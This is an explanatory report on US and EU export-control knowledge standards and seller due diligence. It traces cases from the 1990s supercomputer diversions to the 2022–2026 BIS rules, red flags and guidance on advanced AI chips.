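Suppose instead that everything about the customer checks out. The university installs the servers and uses them for a year. Then its budget shrinks and it sells them to a broker, who ships them to Shenzhen.

The original seller has probably done nothing wrong, because knowledge-based rules generally depend on what the seller knew when it shipped. In a 2005 text of BIS's *Commerce and Foreign Trade* regulations, for example, the nuclear section required a license if the exporter knew of the forbidden use "at the time of the export or reexport". Those who made the later sales are responsible for them. The broker needed a license to send the chips to China, and the university could be liable too if it knew what the broker intended.

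However, a seller may still be responsible for a resale, because knowledge includes awareness that something will probably happen. If the university had ordered far more servers than it could power, or had asked about the warranty in Hong Kong, the seller would have had reason to expect a resale. Kawasaki and her colleagues describe the clearest case, in which an exporter ships to a British distributor and asks it to pass the goods on to Iran. Both companies could then be liable.

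The seller may also get a repair request from Shenzhen. Doing the repair could violate section 764.2(e), even though the original sale was lawful.

### The 2004 proposal

A seller that has made careful inquiries still has no assurance that BIS would agree with its conclusions. BIS tried to provide that assurance in an October 2004 proposal, which would also have changed the definition of knowledge and the list of red flags.

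Under the proposed definition, a company would have had knowledge of a fact if a "reasonable person" in its situation would have concluded that the fact was "more likely than not". The existing test depends on the company's own awareness, which BIS can infer from the company's behavior. The proposed test would have extended to a company that sincerely failed to see what its information implied. BIS would also have dropped the statement that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR.

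The number of red flags would have risen from 12 to 23. The new ones included a delivery address in a free trade zone, a customer that spells its name differently on different shipments, and a customer without suitable facilities for what it has ordered. BIS also explained that a red flag for one company may not be one for another. For example, a freight forwarder might be expected to notice that a stop on the route made no sense, though the exporter could not.

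In return, BIS offered a "safe harbor", a procedure that would protect a diligent seller from being treated as having known about a problem. The seller would comply with the ordinary license requirements, check the parties against the government's lists, and investigate any red flags. Before shipping, it would send BIS a written report of what it had found and how it had resolved the concerns. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days but could reply that it needed longer. If BIS agreed with the seller, or said that it would not respond further, the seller could go ahead. The procedure would not protect a seller that had left something out or actually knew about the forbidden use. Export Law Blog (2006) gave the example of a bakery in Addis Ababa that orders supercomputers. If BIS cleared the sale and the bakery then sent the machines to North Korea, the exporter would not be liable.

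BIS received eighteen comments, and its *Record of Comments* lists Boeing, Sun Microsystems, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports among the commenters. The most common complaint was that BIS had presented a substantive change to the definition as a clarification. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2004), which represents small businesses before other federal agencies, pointed out that courts treat "more likely than not" and "high probability" as different standards of proof. The first means a preponderance of the evidence, while the second corresponds to the more demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence. A small exporter that was safe under the old wording could therefore be liable under the new one.

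BIS had argued that the difference would not matter in practice, because a business that thought a forbidden use more likely than not would already apply for a license or give up the sale. The commenters had the stronger argument, because companies that already did this did not need a new definition, and any others would have become liable for the first time.

Commenters thought the safe harbor was too long and complicated, and several predicted that few companies would use it. A license application might be simpler and quicker, and BIS would not have allowed a seller to pursue both at once. The Office of Advocacy complained that there was no firm deadline for a reply, and reported that the American Bar Association's international lawyers might ask for a 30-day limit. Demand would probably have been small, since BIS found only 149 companies that applied in 2003 for licenses required because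 of what a seller knows about the end use or end user.

BIS withdrew the proposal on October 18, 2006, because it concluded that the changes would neither clarify the public's responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective. The 1996 definition stayed in place, as did the sentence about not changing or interpreting the EAR. Sellers lost little without the safe harbor, since they could still apply for a license or ask for an advisory opinion. But the proposal would have given BIS reports on suspicious orders that sellers had decided were harmless, which would have shown how well sellers were judging their customers.

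### The European tests

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation uses different thresholds. Its catch-all covers unlisted goods that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in military goods exported without permission. An exporter that is "aware" that its goods are intended for one of these purposes must notify its national authority, which decides whether to require an authorization. Member states may also require an authorization when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" such a use.

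The American standard seems to fall between the two European tests, awareness and grounds for suspicion. In its 2024 guidelines on surveillance technology, the European Commission interpreted "aware" as positive knowledge, but added that an exporter could not simply remain passive. A seller with an unexplained freight forwarder on its order form would seldom be aware in that sense, but it might well have grounds for suspicion. In a country that has adopted the stricter test, it would then need an authorization, even though the same facts might not meet the American standard of a high probability.

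The European tests also cover a narrower set of uses. If a seller suspects that a reseller's real customer is a Chinese company training a commercial chatbot, that suspicion alone would not trigger the EU catch-all, because the company is not making weapons. Under the American chip rules, the location of the company's headquarters is enough to trigger controls.

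## What happened when computer makers judged their own customers in the 1990s?

The closest test of a know-your-customer duty for computing hardware began in January 1996, when the Clinton administration gave American computer makers much of the job of vetting their foreign customers. A company could sell many powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China without a license if it judged the buyer to be civilian. By the spring of 1997, American machines had reached two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military institute.

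### The rules of 1996

Officials set the limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This measured a computer's peak speed, and its speed on a real task could be much lower. In 1998, a new personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor scored about 408 MTOPS, about twice the 195 that had defined a supercomputer in 1991.

Officials also sorted countries into four "tiers" by risk. The limits below come from *Export Controls* (1998), a study by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).

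| Tier | Countries | Sales that needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | None |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland, South Africa and Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for everyone else |
| 4 | Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | Nearly all, and officials would normally refuse |

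The hard cases were sales of computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, because the need for a license depended on who the buyer was, and the seller had to determine that. If it decided the buyer was civilian, it could ship under a license exception, a standing permission like the old general licenses. The Bureau of Export Administration explained when it drafted the new regulations in 1995 that an exporter using an exception was itself certifying that it had met the terms. The exporter also had to record the end user, the end use and every intermediary. A seller with doubts could ask the Commerce Department to look into the buyer.

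The government approved 395 licenses for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997. Meanwhile, exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330, even though the later count left out machines below 2,000 MTOPS. Almost 96 percent of the computers exported in the first two years did not have an individual license.

### Silicon Graphics and Chelyabinsk-70

In September 1996, the California company Silicon Graphics shipped four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear warhead design centers. The sale went through a distributor in Moscow. According to *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*, an article in the weapons proliferation newsletter Risk Report, each machine could run at 4,400 MTOPS with enough processors installed.

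Silicon Graphics told the Commerce Department that it had understood the computers were for modeling water pollution from radioactive substances. It repeated in a public statement that it had shipped them for environmental research (Silicon Graphics, 1997). One of its vice presidents told the Risk Report that the company hadn't applied for a license because it did not know Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site.

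Silicon Graphics could easily have found out that the laboratory developed nuclear weapons. A 1995 Commerce Department guide to Russian military sites, published for American exporters, gave the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons" and listed no civilian products. Hewlett-Packard and IBM seem to have recognized the customer, since both had applied for licenses to sell it similar computers. The White House refused them at about the time Silicon Graphics shipped. It isn't clear whether Silicon Graphics knew about those applications. If it didn't, the case fits the old complaint that officials would warn one exporter about a customer without telling its rivals.

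The Bureau of Export Administration (2001) charged Silicon Graphics with shipping without a license and, separately, with knowing or having reason to know that it needed one. In January 2003, the company pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to a criminal fine of $1 million, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced. The company also paid a civil penalty of $182,000, which covered these shipments and others, including processors for Israel's Ministry of Defense. The bureau barred it from exporting to Russia for three years but suspended the ban. The guilty plea is hard to reconcile with the company's claim of ignorance, because a criminal violation generally has to be willful.

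Silicon Graphics had also sold a computer about twice as powerful to the Chinese Academy of Sciences without a license, the company acknowledged in Risk Report's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer*. The academy helped develop China's long-range missiles.

### IBM and Arzamas-16

IBM's Moscow subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, began negotiating in early 1995 with agents for Arzamas-16, Russia's other main warhead laboratory. Prosecutors said the subsidiary knew from the start that the laboratory did research on nuclear explosives. *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998), in the Washington Post, reported that the subsidiary first applied for a license. After officials refused, it hid the sales through transactions in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and Russia.

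The subsidiary told IBM's headquarters that the 17 machines were for oil field research. A Russian employee of IBM then installed at least 16 of them at the weapons laboratory. Headquarters could therefore have learned the truth from IBM's own staff, and the earlier refusal was a good reason to ask.

On July 31, 1998, the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts. According to the Justice Department's announcement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *IBM Computer Exports Violation* (1998), it admitted having "reason to believe" that the laboratory would use the computers in work on nuclear explosives. The court fined it $8.5 million, the legal maximum and about four times the $2.1 million the sales brought in. The subsidiary also paid a $171,000 civil penalty, and the Commerce Department imposed a two-year export ban but suspended it. Prosecutors said the parent company had done nothing wrong.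 Russia declined to return the computers.

### Sun and the Changsha institute

The third case concerned a single Sun Microsystems server, rated at about 2,700 MTOPS. The February 1997 export declaration listed its final destination as a Hong Kong warehouse owned by a reseller, Automated Systems. But the Bureau of Export Administration (2001) charged that the reseller forwarded the server in March to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a military institute on the Chinese mainland.

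The false destination mattered because Hong Kong was in tier 2, where exporters could sell a server of this size to any buyer without a license, while China was in tier 3, where sales to military buyers required one.

Sun and the U.S. government disagreed about what the company knew. Sun said publicly that it had sold equipment to a Hong Kong reseller, which later sold it to organizations in China (Associated Press, 2002). The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) alleged that a Sun subsidiary in Hong Kong had conspired with the reseller and others to conceal the buyer, and had caused investigators to receive a false statement that the customer was "China Scientific Inst." and the end use "city electricity". According to further charges that the Bureau of Industry and Security later settled, a Sun employee altered a compliance letter after investigators subpoenaed it, changing the end use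 from "Education Only" to "Electricity City".

Anyone who looked into the institute could have discovered that it is also called the National University of Defense Technology and that it taught courses on missile and rocket development. But a seller that only checked the government's lists would have found nothing, because the university was first listed in February 2015, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's notice *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*.

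In December 2003, Sun and two subsidiaries agreed to pay $291,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003). The settlement also covered two servers for the Egyptian army and breaches of license conditions. The reseller paid $22,000. In a statement to the Los Angeles Times, Sun said it settled "without admitting or denying the allegations". The sums were small for a large computer company and came almost seven years after the shipment.

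### Did the sellers lack information?

People within IBM's corporate group knew who the customer was, as did people within Sun's if the charges were accurate. Silicon Graphics ignored a fact that the government had published. More intelligence from Washington would have done little to prevent any of these sales. Better internal controls and a greater fear of punishment would have helped more.

But investigators are most likely to build a case when someone has left evidence of what they knew. An honest seller fooled by a well-run front company might never have come to their attention, and might not have broken a knowledge-based rule at all. GAO was more concerned about this kind of failure. Industry and government officials told its auditors that sellers often couldn't tell military buyers from civilian ones in some tier 3 countries, particularly China, because only the government had the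 necessary information.

Resellers made the problem worse. One computer maker told GAO that it sold to foreign companies, which then resold to end users it didn't know. Another collected "end-use statements" from its resellers instead of the actual users, and recorded the purpose of several sales as "resale". A third required its resellers by contract to identify the final users and get statements from them, which suggests that the other two could have learned more by requiring the same.

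The three cases involved 22 computers. Companies reported sending 220 high-performance computers to tier 3 countries between January 1996 and September 1997, though that total may not include all 22. These figures do not establish a diversion rate of one in ten, but the known cases were not trivial compared with the size of the trade.

### The Entity List

In 1997, Commerce began publishing the Entity List, which names foreign end users that pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to weapons programs. At first, these were programs for weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that publication puts exporters on notice about sales to the listed buyers. Under the 1991 rules, officials could already tell an individual exporter that a sale needed a license. The public list notified all exporters at once, so a seller could no longer claim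 that it hadn't heard of a listed buyer.

In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment had already discussed a proposal for a regular government bulletin to help exporters recognize suspect buyers. It had also weighed the risks of publishing suspicions. Those risks may help explain why a list leaves out some buyers that officials worry about, but nothing in the public record explains why the Changsha institute stayed off this list until 2015.

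### Ten days' notice

Congress thought that sellers might not know enough about their customers' activities, and it gave the government back part of the screening that it believed the administration had left to sellers. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997, required exporters to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce passed each notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any agency objected in writing within ten days, the seller had to apply for a license; otherwise it could ship the computer.

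The notices provide something rare, a set of customers whom sellers had judged to be civilian and whom the government then judged for itself. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) covers the first 13 months, from February 1998 to March 1999:

| What happened to the notices | Number |
|---|---|
| Government raised no objection | 828 |
| Government required a license application | 101 |
| Notice was incomplete and went back to the seller | 9 |
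| Total | 938 |

Of the 101 applications, officials approved 16, with conditions, and denied six. They returned the other 79 without a decision, often because the exporter didn't supply missing information in time or asked for the application back. A return in effect blocked the sale. Some exporters sold the customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

The government objected to about 11 percent of the sales that sellers had thought were acceptable. This is probably the best available measure of how often the two disagreed, but it doesn't show how often sellers were wrong. Agencies objected because a buyer might have been involved in military work, and no one tested most of those suspicions. Many of the 21 objections to sales to India followed from sanctions that the United States imposed after India's nuclear tests in May 1998. Others rested on human rights concerns. Sellers had also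 applied directly for 146 licenses in roughly the same period, so they had identified some of the sensitive sales themselves.

The objections to Chinese buyers show what the government could add to a seller's own judgment. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications users, which its officials believed had close ties to the military. To a computer salesperson, these buyers would have looked like ordinary telephone companies buying servers.

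GAO also checked whether agencies were now objecting to buyers that had received computers without a license before the act, and found nine. Commerce replied that these were only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed sales, while GAO thought they showed that the notices were working. Both arguments are reasonable, but the agencies objected to four of the nine, all Indian buyers, because of the sanctions. In the other five cases, four in China and one in Israel, the government may have had concerns about the buyer that the seller had missed.

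### Checks after shipment

The same act required Commerce to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a tier 3 country. An American official visited the site and compared the machine's serial number with the records. The official also asked whether anyone had upgraded it or could use it remotely, and whether the security around it seemed excessive for a commercial business.

In the first year, exporters reported 390 computers, and Commerce completed visits to check 104 of them. It checked about half the machines outside China but only one of the 191 sent to China. China did not allow these visits until June 1998, and refused them for the 105 machines shipped before then. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese government certificate for the end user that the new arrangement required. Commerce did not make exporters obtain these certificates until February 1999.

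All 104 completed checks were favorable, meaning an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. One unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. This matches the case of the two Sun servers in Egypt, which also went through a distributor, but GAO did not name the seller.

A favorable check was weak evidence of how a computer was being used. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal a computer's use, and that the officials who made the checks had no special training in computers. Experts could have examined the machine's internal data, but this would have been expensive and more intrusive than many owners would accept. Some licenses allowed log inspections or remote monitoring, much like the supercomputer security plans of the 1980s. But Commerce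 officials said they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits, and regarded the monitoring as the exporter's job.

The checks still had some value as a deterrent, because a buyer who had moved the machine would have had to explain why it was missing. They gave much weaker assurance that a buyer who kept the machine was using it for civilian work.

### Why the limits kept rising

The administration had based the 1996 limits largely on a Stanford University study that Commerce and Defense had commissioned. Its researchers concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already "uncontrollable", and that machines of 7,000 would be by 1997. They meant that governments and companies would be unwilling to pay to keep track of so many machines, not that control was physically impossible. They argued that owners would begin replacing a model after it had been on the open market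 for about two years, and that its maker would lose track of the old machines.

GAO thought the administration had accepted this too easily. The researchers had offered no empirical evidence for their thresholds and hadn't estimated the cost of control. Officials also couldn't explain why they still limited military buyers to 2,000 MTOPS if nothing below 4,000 was controllable. GAO also found that tier 3 countries could not readily get unrestricted computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers. American companies dominated the market, and Japan and Germany had similar controls.

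Commerce answered that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept in a global market. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that the United States helped to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. GAO had the stronger argument about the evidence in 1996, but ordinary computers improved so quickly over the next few years that the limits became hard to defend on any grounds.

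| Date | Limit for unlicensed sales to tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones (the latter after six months) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in six years, including a change in February 2000 that the table omits. In August 2000, the government also stopped setting separate limits for civilian and military buyers. Sellers of computers below 28,000 MTOPS no longer had to make this troublesome distinction, although the older catch-all rules on weapons programs still applied.

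Buyers could also increase a computer's power after it arrived. Some designs let an owner add processors without the maker's help or knowledge, so a machine could leave the United States below the limit and later exceed it. GAO asked agencies for evidence that countries of concern had done this with American machines, but the agencies provided none. Researchers had suggested rating each computer at the highest performance it could reach, or physically modifying exported machines to prevent upgrades.

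Neither of those measures would have stopped clustering, in which a buyer connects many small computers so that they work on one problem. The ratings of 69 of the Pentium II computers mentioned earlier would add up to more than 28,000 MTOPS. By 2000, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective, and analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". But officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said clusters were easier to build than to run, because without a vendor's software the operators had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand.

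Government experts and industry representatives also agreed that MTOPS had become a poor measure, since it did not reflect newer processor designs or clustering. A technical committee advising Commerce examined three alternatives, but none dealt with clusters. By the time of GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the government had replaced MTOPS with "weighted teraflops". The current regulations, published online in the eCFR, call the measure Adjusted Peak Performance and still include a duty to report shipments of powerful computers to tier 3 countries.

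### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

The methods used to deceive sellers, or to help sellers deceive the government, have changed little since the 1990s. AI chip smugglers have also bought through resellers in places with looser rules and given harmless-sounding end uses. The IBM case shows a risk at any large company with foreign subsidiaries, because headquarters can check only the customer that its local staff describe.

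In 1997, a computer maker had to decide whether a Chinese telephone company or university was really military, which even the government found difficult. Sellers of advanced chips now face a simpler question in one important respect, because the rules apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country. Owners can hide their identity, but the location of a company's headquarters is a more definite fact than its military connections.

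This also makes an inspection more useful. Finding a computer in the right building in 1998 did not show that its owner was using it for civilian work. Inspectors who find AI servers at the declared data center today can rule out BIS's main concern, that the servers were shipped to China, though the inspection won't show who is renting them.

Clustering is still possible, but it is a less complete way around the rules. A buyer would need four chips just below 4,800 TPP to match one H100 on paper. The performance density test, which had no equivalent in the 1990s rules, would also catch many such chips.

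In the 1990s, ordinary computers became powerful enough to fall under export controls, and this is the part of that experience most likely to recur. Even a gaming processor is controlled once it reaches 4,800 TPP. As more consumer products pass that level, BIS will have to choose between raising the limit and asking sellers to vet buyers of mass-market goods, the same choice Commerce faced with the personal computer.

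## How have the old expectations been rewritten for sellers of AI chips?

When BIS first restricted advanced AI chips, in October 2022, a seller mainly had to know how powerful the chip was and which country it was going to. The license requirement covered China, including Hong Kong, but not Macau. In its *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule*, BIS only "encouraged" exporters to conduct due diligence on shipments to Macau. A Chinese cloud company could generally still buy the same chips for a data center it owned in Singapore or Frankfurt.

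One commenter on the 2022 rule argued that exporters' sophisticated compliance programs reduced the need for further controls. BIS (2023) replied that companies design such programs to follow the rules as written. The reply was fair, because under that rule a careful seller could have confirmed that a data center in Frankfurt was real, learned that a Chinese company owned it, and still lawfully shipped the chips.

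### The buyer's ultimate parent

BIS closed this gap with a rule that took effect on November 17, 2023. The rule extended the license requirement to most countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover national security concerns, missile proliferation and arms embargoes, because chips might pass through them to China. Everywhere else, including in allied countries, a seller now needed a license if it knew that the chips were destined for a company headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country, or for one whose ultimate parent was headquartered there.

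BIS explained that without a headquarters test, Chinese companies could set up cloud services or servers abroad and keep training AI models there. It also told commenters that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, had made it much harder for officials and exporters to identify purely civilian sales. Under a headquarters test, the seller does not have to decide whether a sale is purely civilian.

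The test mattered even where a license was already required, because BIS would presumptively approve a sale to a local firm in a newly covered country outside Group D:5 but presumptively deny one to a subsidiary of a Chinese company.

A seller has to ask who ultimately owns the buyer and where that owner is headquartered, and may have to ask the same about other companies in the sale. For chips made abroad with American technology, BIS specified that the requirement applies when a restricted-country company is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user. A seller who checks only the data center's owner could miss a Chinese-owned reseller in the middle.

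It isn't always clear where a company is headquartered. A company might have its registered office in the Cayman Islands, its executives in Singapore and most of its engineers in Shanghai. BIS imposed the headquarters test in its 2023 rule without defining "headquartered". At the same time, it asked the public how to define the term and whether companies could get the information they needed to assess a foreign buyer.

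BIS did make it easier for later sellers in the chain, such as foreign distributors, to see that they had bought controlled goods. It required exporters to put the control list entry for advanced chips and servers on the commercial invoice. Foreign companies had asked BIS for more information of this kind.

### The new red flags

Several commenters wanted red flags written for advanced chips, as BIS had done earlier for military parts. BIS added five in October 2023, eight in December 2024 and one in January 2025. Many concern chip factories or their equipment. The table lists the ones most relevant to selling or servicing chips and servers, or renting out their computing power, numbered as in BIS's list.

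| Number | Added | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | October 2023 | The customer makes items for companies in Macau or a Group D:5 country that are involved with supercomputers |
| 18 | October 2023 | The seller knows that the customer intends to make supercomputers or chips in a way that the rules would restrict |
| 21 | December 2024 | The seller can't tell who will ultimately own or use the goods |
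| 22 | December 2024 | The seller has reason to doubt that anyone obtained a required license for the item, for instance when a customer wants it repaired |
| 23 | December 2024 | A customer wants service on an item that a third party has altered for a more advanced use |
| 24 | December 2024 | A new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a company on the Entity List |
| 25 | December 2024 | A new customer wants something the seller designed or modified for a customer that is now on the Entity List |
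| 28 | January 2025 | A cloud provider would help train certain advanced AI models for a company based outside a list of favored countries |

Red flags 24 and 25 help catch a company on the Entity List that starts again under another name. A seller that has lost a customer to the list can check each new customer against its own records. If the same engineers soon order the same equipment for an unfamiliar firm, the seller may notice the connection before officials do.

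Under red flag 22, a seller also has to consider sales it had no part in. For example, before repairing H100 servers in Shenzhen, a server maker has to find out how they got there, even if somebody else sold them.

Red flag 28 is the only one in the table that lost its purpose in November 2026. It came from the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in which the Biden administration planned license requirements for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights (the learned numerical values) of certain AI models. The other red flags are based on controls that BIS kept, so sellers should still follow them. BIS also added a red flag for the new controls on rented computing power. The National Law Review reports that an exporter now has a red flag to resolve if a foreign data center cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers.

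### The warning signs of May 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required government review of many more chip sales. When BIS abandoned it on May 13, 2025, sellers remained responsible for judging most buyers outside the countries where sales already required a license. That day, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which advises sellers on how to judge buyers and lists eleven warning signs drawn up in response to smuggling schemes BIS had identified.

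Several warning signs concern the address. BIS advises sellers to be suspicious if they don't know where the buyer will finally install the chips, or if a buyer gives only a home address for more chips than one person could use. Another warning sign is a declared end user whose only premises are a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.

Another sign is an address that matches or resembles that of a party on the government's lists of restricted companies and people. A seller that searches those lists only by name would miss this, so it has to compare addresses too. Some matches will be innocent, since many unrelated companies can share an office tower or a registration agent.

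BIS also asks sellers to consider whether the chips could run where the buyer says they will. It is a warning sign if a data center "does not or cannot affirm" that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers. This is one of the more useful signs, because a smuggler can rent a convincing office cheaply but would have much more trouble securing a building with several megawatts of spare power. It works less well if the smuggler names a real data center belonging to someone else, so BIS recommends confirming that the end user has permission to operate there.

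Two of the signs are so broad that they are hard to use. The first is a customer who had never received advanced chips from abroad before October 2022. The second is a customer who had received some, but whose imports rose significantly afterward. Together they describe almost every company that has entered or expanded in the AI business since then. Both signs are reasonable ways to spot an intermediary that appeared soon after the controls did. But a red flag calls for an inquiry, so sellers would have to inquire into a large share of ordinary sales.

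### Checks for a new customer

BIS also listed checks that companies "should take for new customers" and when evaluating cloud providers, even if nothing looks wrong. These checks matter most for buyers outside Country Group A:1, which is mostly American allies. The seller should find out when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, and whether its business fits the order. It should also tell the customer about the license requirements and ask for a signed certification naming the end user and end use.

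BIS recommends notifying and certifying "domestic or foreign customers". A smuggler can buy servers in the United States and then ship them abroad, so checking customers only at export is too late. Without this advice, an American seller might think export rules were the reseller's problem, because selling a server to a reseller in Texas is not normally an export.

For a data center, the seller should get a written statement that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS calls it a best practice to visit the site or have an independent auditor confirm the statement. A visit or audit would give the seller better evidence than the buyer's word, which was all many exporters had in the 1990s.

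Data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers deserve extra scrutiny because they could provide enough computing power to train AI models for restricted-country companies. Ten megawatts would power about 14,000 H100s at 700 watts each, but fewer in practice because the rest of each server and the cooling also use electricity. The threshold helps identify large sites, but smaller ones can still matter, since the 758 H100s that reach the limit in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power would draw only about half a megawatt.

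BIS ended with a model questionnaire in which a customer would say whether it planned to use the chips itself, hold them in stock, resell them to a named buyer, or rent out their computing power. The customer would also state where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and promise to pass the export requirements on to its own customers. BIS advises the seller to look for mistakes in the answers, such as a phone number that doesn't match the customer's stated country, and says that refusing to answer may itself be a red flag.

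### Training models for restricted-country companies

The same document includes a policy statement on a problem that the headquarters test had not clearly covered. For example, a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could buy the chips and use them to train a model for a company in Beijing. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS now says that its 2023 rule covered this arrangement all along, which surprised many companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

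In May 2025, BIS relied instead on the older catch-all controls on weapons programs and military intelligence. It identified three activities that might need a license:

- selling chips to a cloud provider, knowing that it will use them to train AI models for restricted-country companies
- transferring chips that a cloud provider already has, including by a change of use, knowing that they will serve this purpose
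- supporting such training as an American person or company, for instance under a service contract

However, a license is required only if the person also knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A seller that is certain the Malaysian company is training a model for a firm in Beijing needs no license if it believes the model is a shopping assistant. Few sellers would have firm evidence of what a customer's customer will do with a model that doesn't exist yet.

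The BIS statement mattered more as a warning. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) interpreted it as raising a red flag whenever chips go to a data center that trains models for restricted-country companies. The seller would then have to look into possible military uses before shipping. BIS also warned that foreign companies could be put on the Entity List for training models that might support weapons programs or military intelligence, even if they had broken no rule. A cloud provider that depends on American chips might fear being listed more than a fine.

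### Overseas subsidiaries

The headquarters test became uncertain in 2025. BIS had first placed it in section 744.23 of the EAR, among the end-user controls. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the new requirements, and sellers had to work out whether this also applied to the old requirement it had moved.

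Before 2025, sellers needed a license to ship H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt. If BIS had suspended everything in the Diffusion Rule, a server maker could now ship to that subsidiary as freely as to any German firm.

BIS answered a year later, on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Sellers still needed a license to sell to companies from restricted countries, wherever those companies were located. The suspension covered only sales to other buyers. On June 17, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that this applied to servers containing the chips as well as to the chips themselves.

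According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the guidance came just after the Government Accountability Office found that BIS had not given Congress and the Comptroller General the notices required to put its non-enforcement policy into effect. The firm concluded that this failure did not affect the older license requirements. Still, it can't have reassured sellers who were relying on an announcement instead of the regulations.

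BIS offered some relief to data centers that already had the chips. Until further notice, the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of the chips. But BIS did not define the term, and Baker McKenzie noted that it could cover several of the businesses involved in running one data center. The firm advised operators to reassess their obligations whenever they took on new customers, added capacity or changed their services.

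The guidance also confirmed that, although BIS had reviewed applications to send certain chips to China case by case since January 2026, it kept the presumption of denial for the overseas subsidiaries of restricted-country companies (Federal Register, 2026). Oddly, a Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting one of these chips in Shanghai than in Frankfurt. The case-by-case policy did carry conditions that an ordinary sale abroad would not, including a requirement that recipients check their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

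### Does the seller now have a duty to investigate?

Many of BIS's recent statements seem to replace the old duty, under which a seller had to inquire only after noticing something wrong. BIS wrote in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that exporters "must continue to conduct due diligence". It recommended the May 2025 checks for every new customer. After the May 2026 guidance, Crowell & Moring (2026) advised exporters to conduct "rigorous end-user diligence", including analysis of who ultimately owns each customer.

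Under the 1980s list of warning signs, a seller might notice that a buyer was evasive or wanted to pay cash. In the 2025 list, missing information can itself be a red flag, such as not knowing the installation address or being unable to determine where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. A seller who never asks will have these red flags on every sale to an unfamiliar company, so it cannot reasonably wait for suspicious circumstances before making inquiries.

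But in May 2025 BIS described these checks as best practices and did not turn them into regulations. Agency guidance can explain a legal duty but ordinarily can't create one. BIS said that the checks "can assist companies", and told sellers who already used their own customer certifications that its suggestions were "not meant to replace" them. BIS still recognized no general duty, in the supplement to the regulations, to check a customer's statements when there is no red flag.

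BIS could have made the checks binding without much delay, because Congress has exempted its export rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. It may have preferred guidance because a seller of 20 servers and a seller of 20,000 need different procedures. The disadvantage of guidance is that careful companies bear the cost of checking, while a careless competitor can undercut them until one of its shipments is diverted.

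If a seller ignores a missing address or an unexplained parent company, BIS could use that against the seller, as it could with any other red flag. The seller would have difficulty arguing that it couldn't have been expected to ask a question BIS had published.

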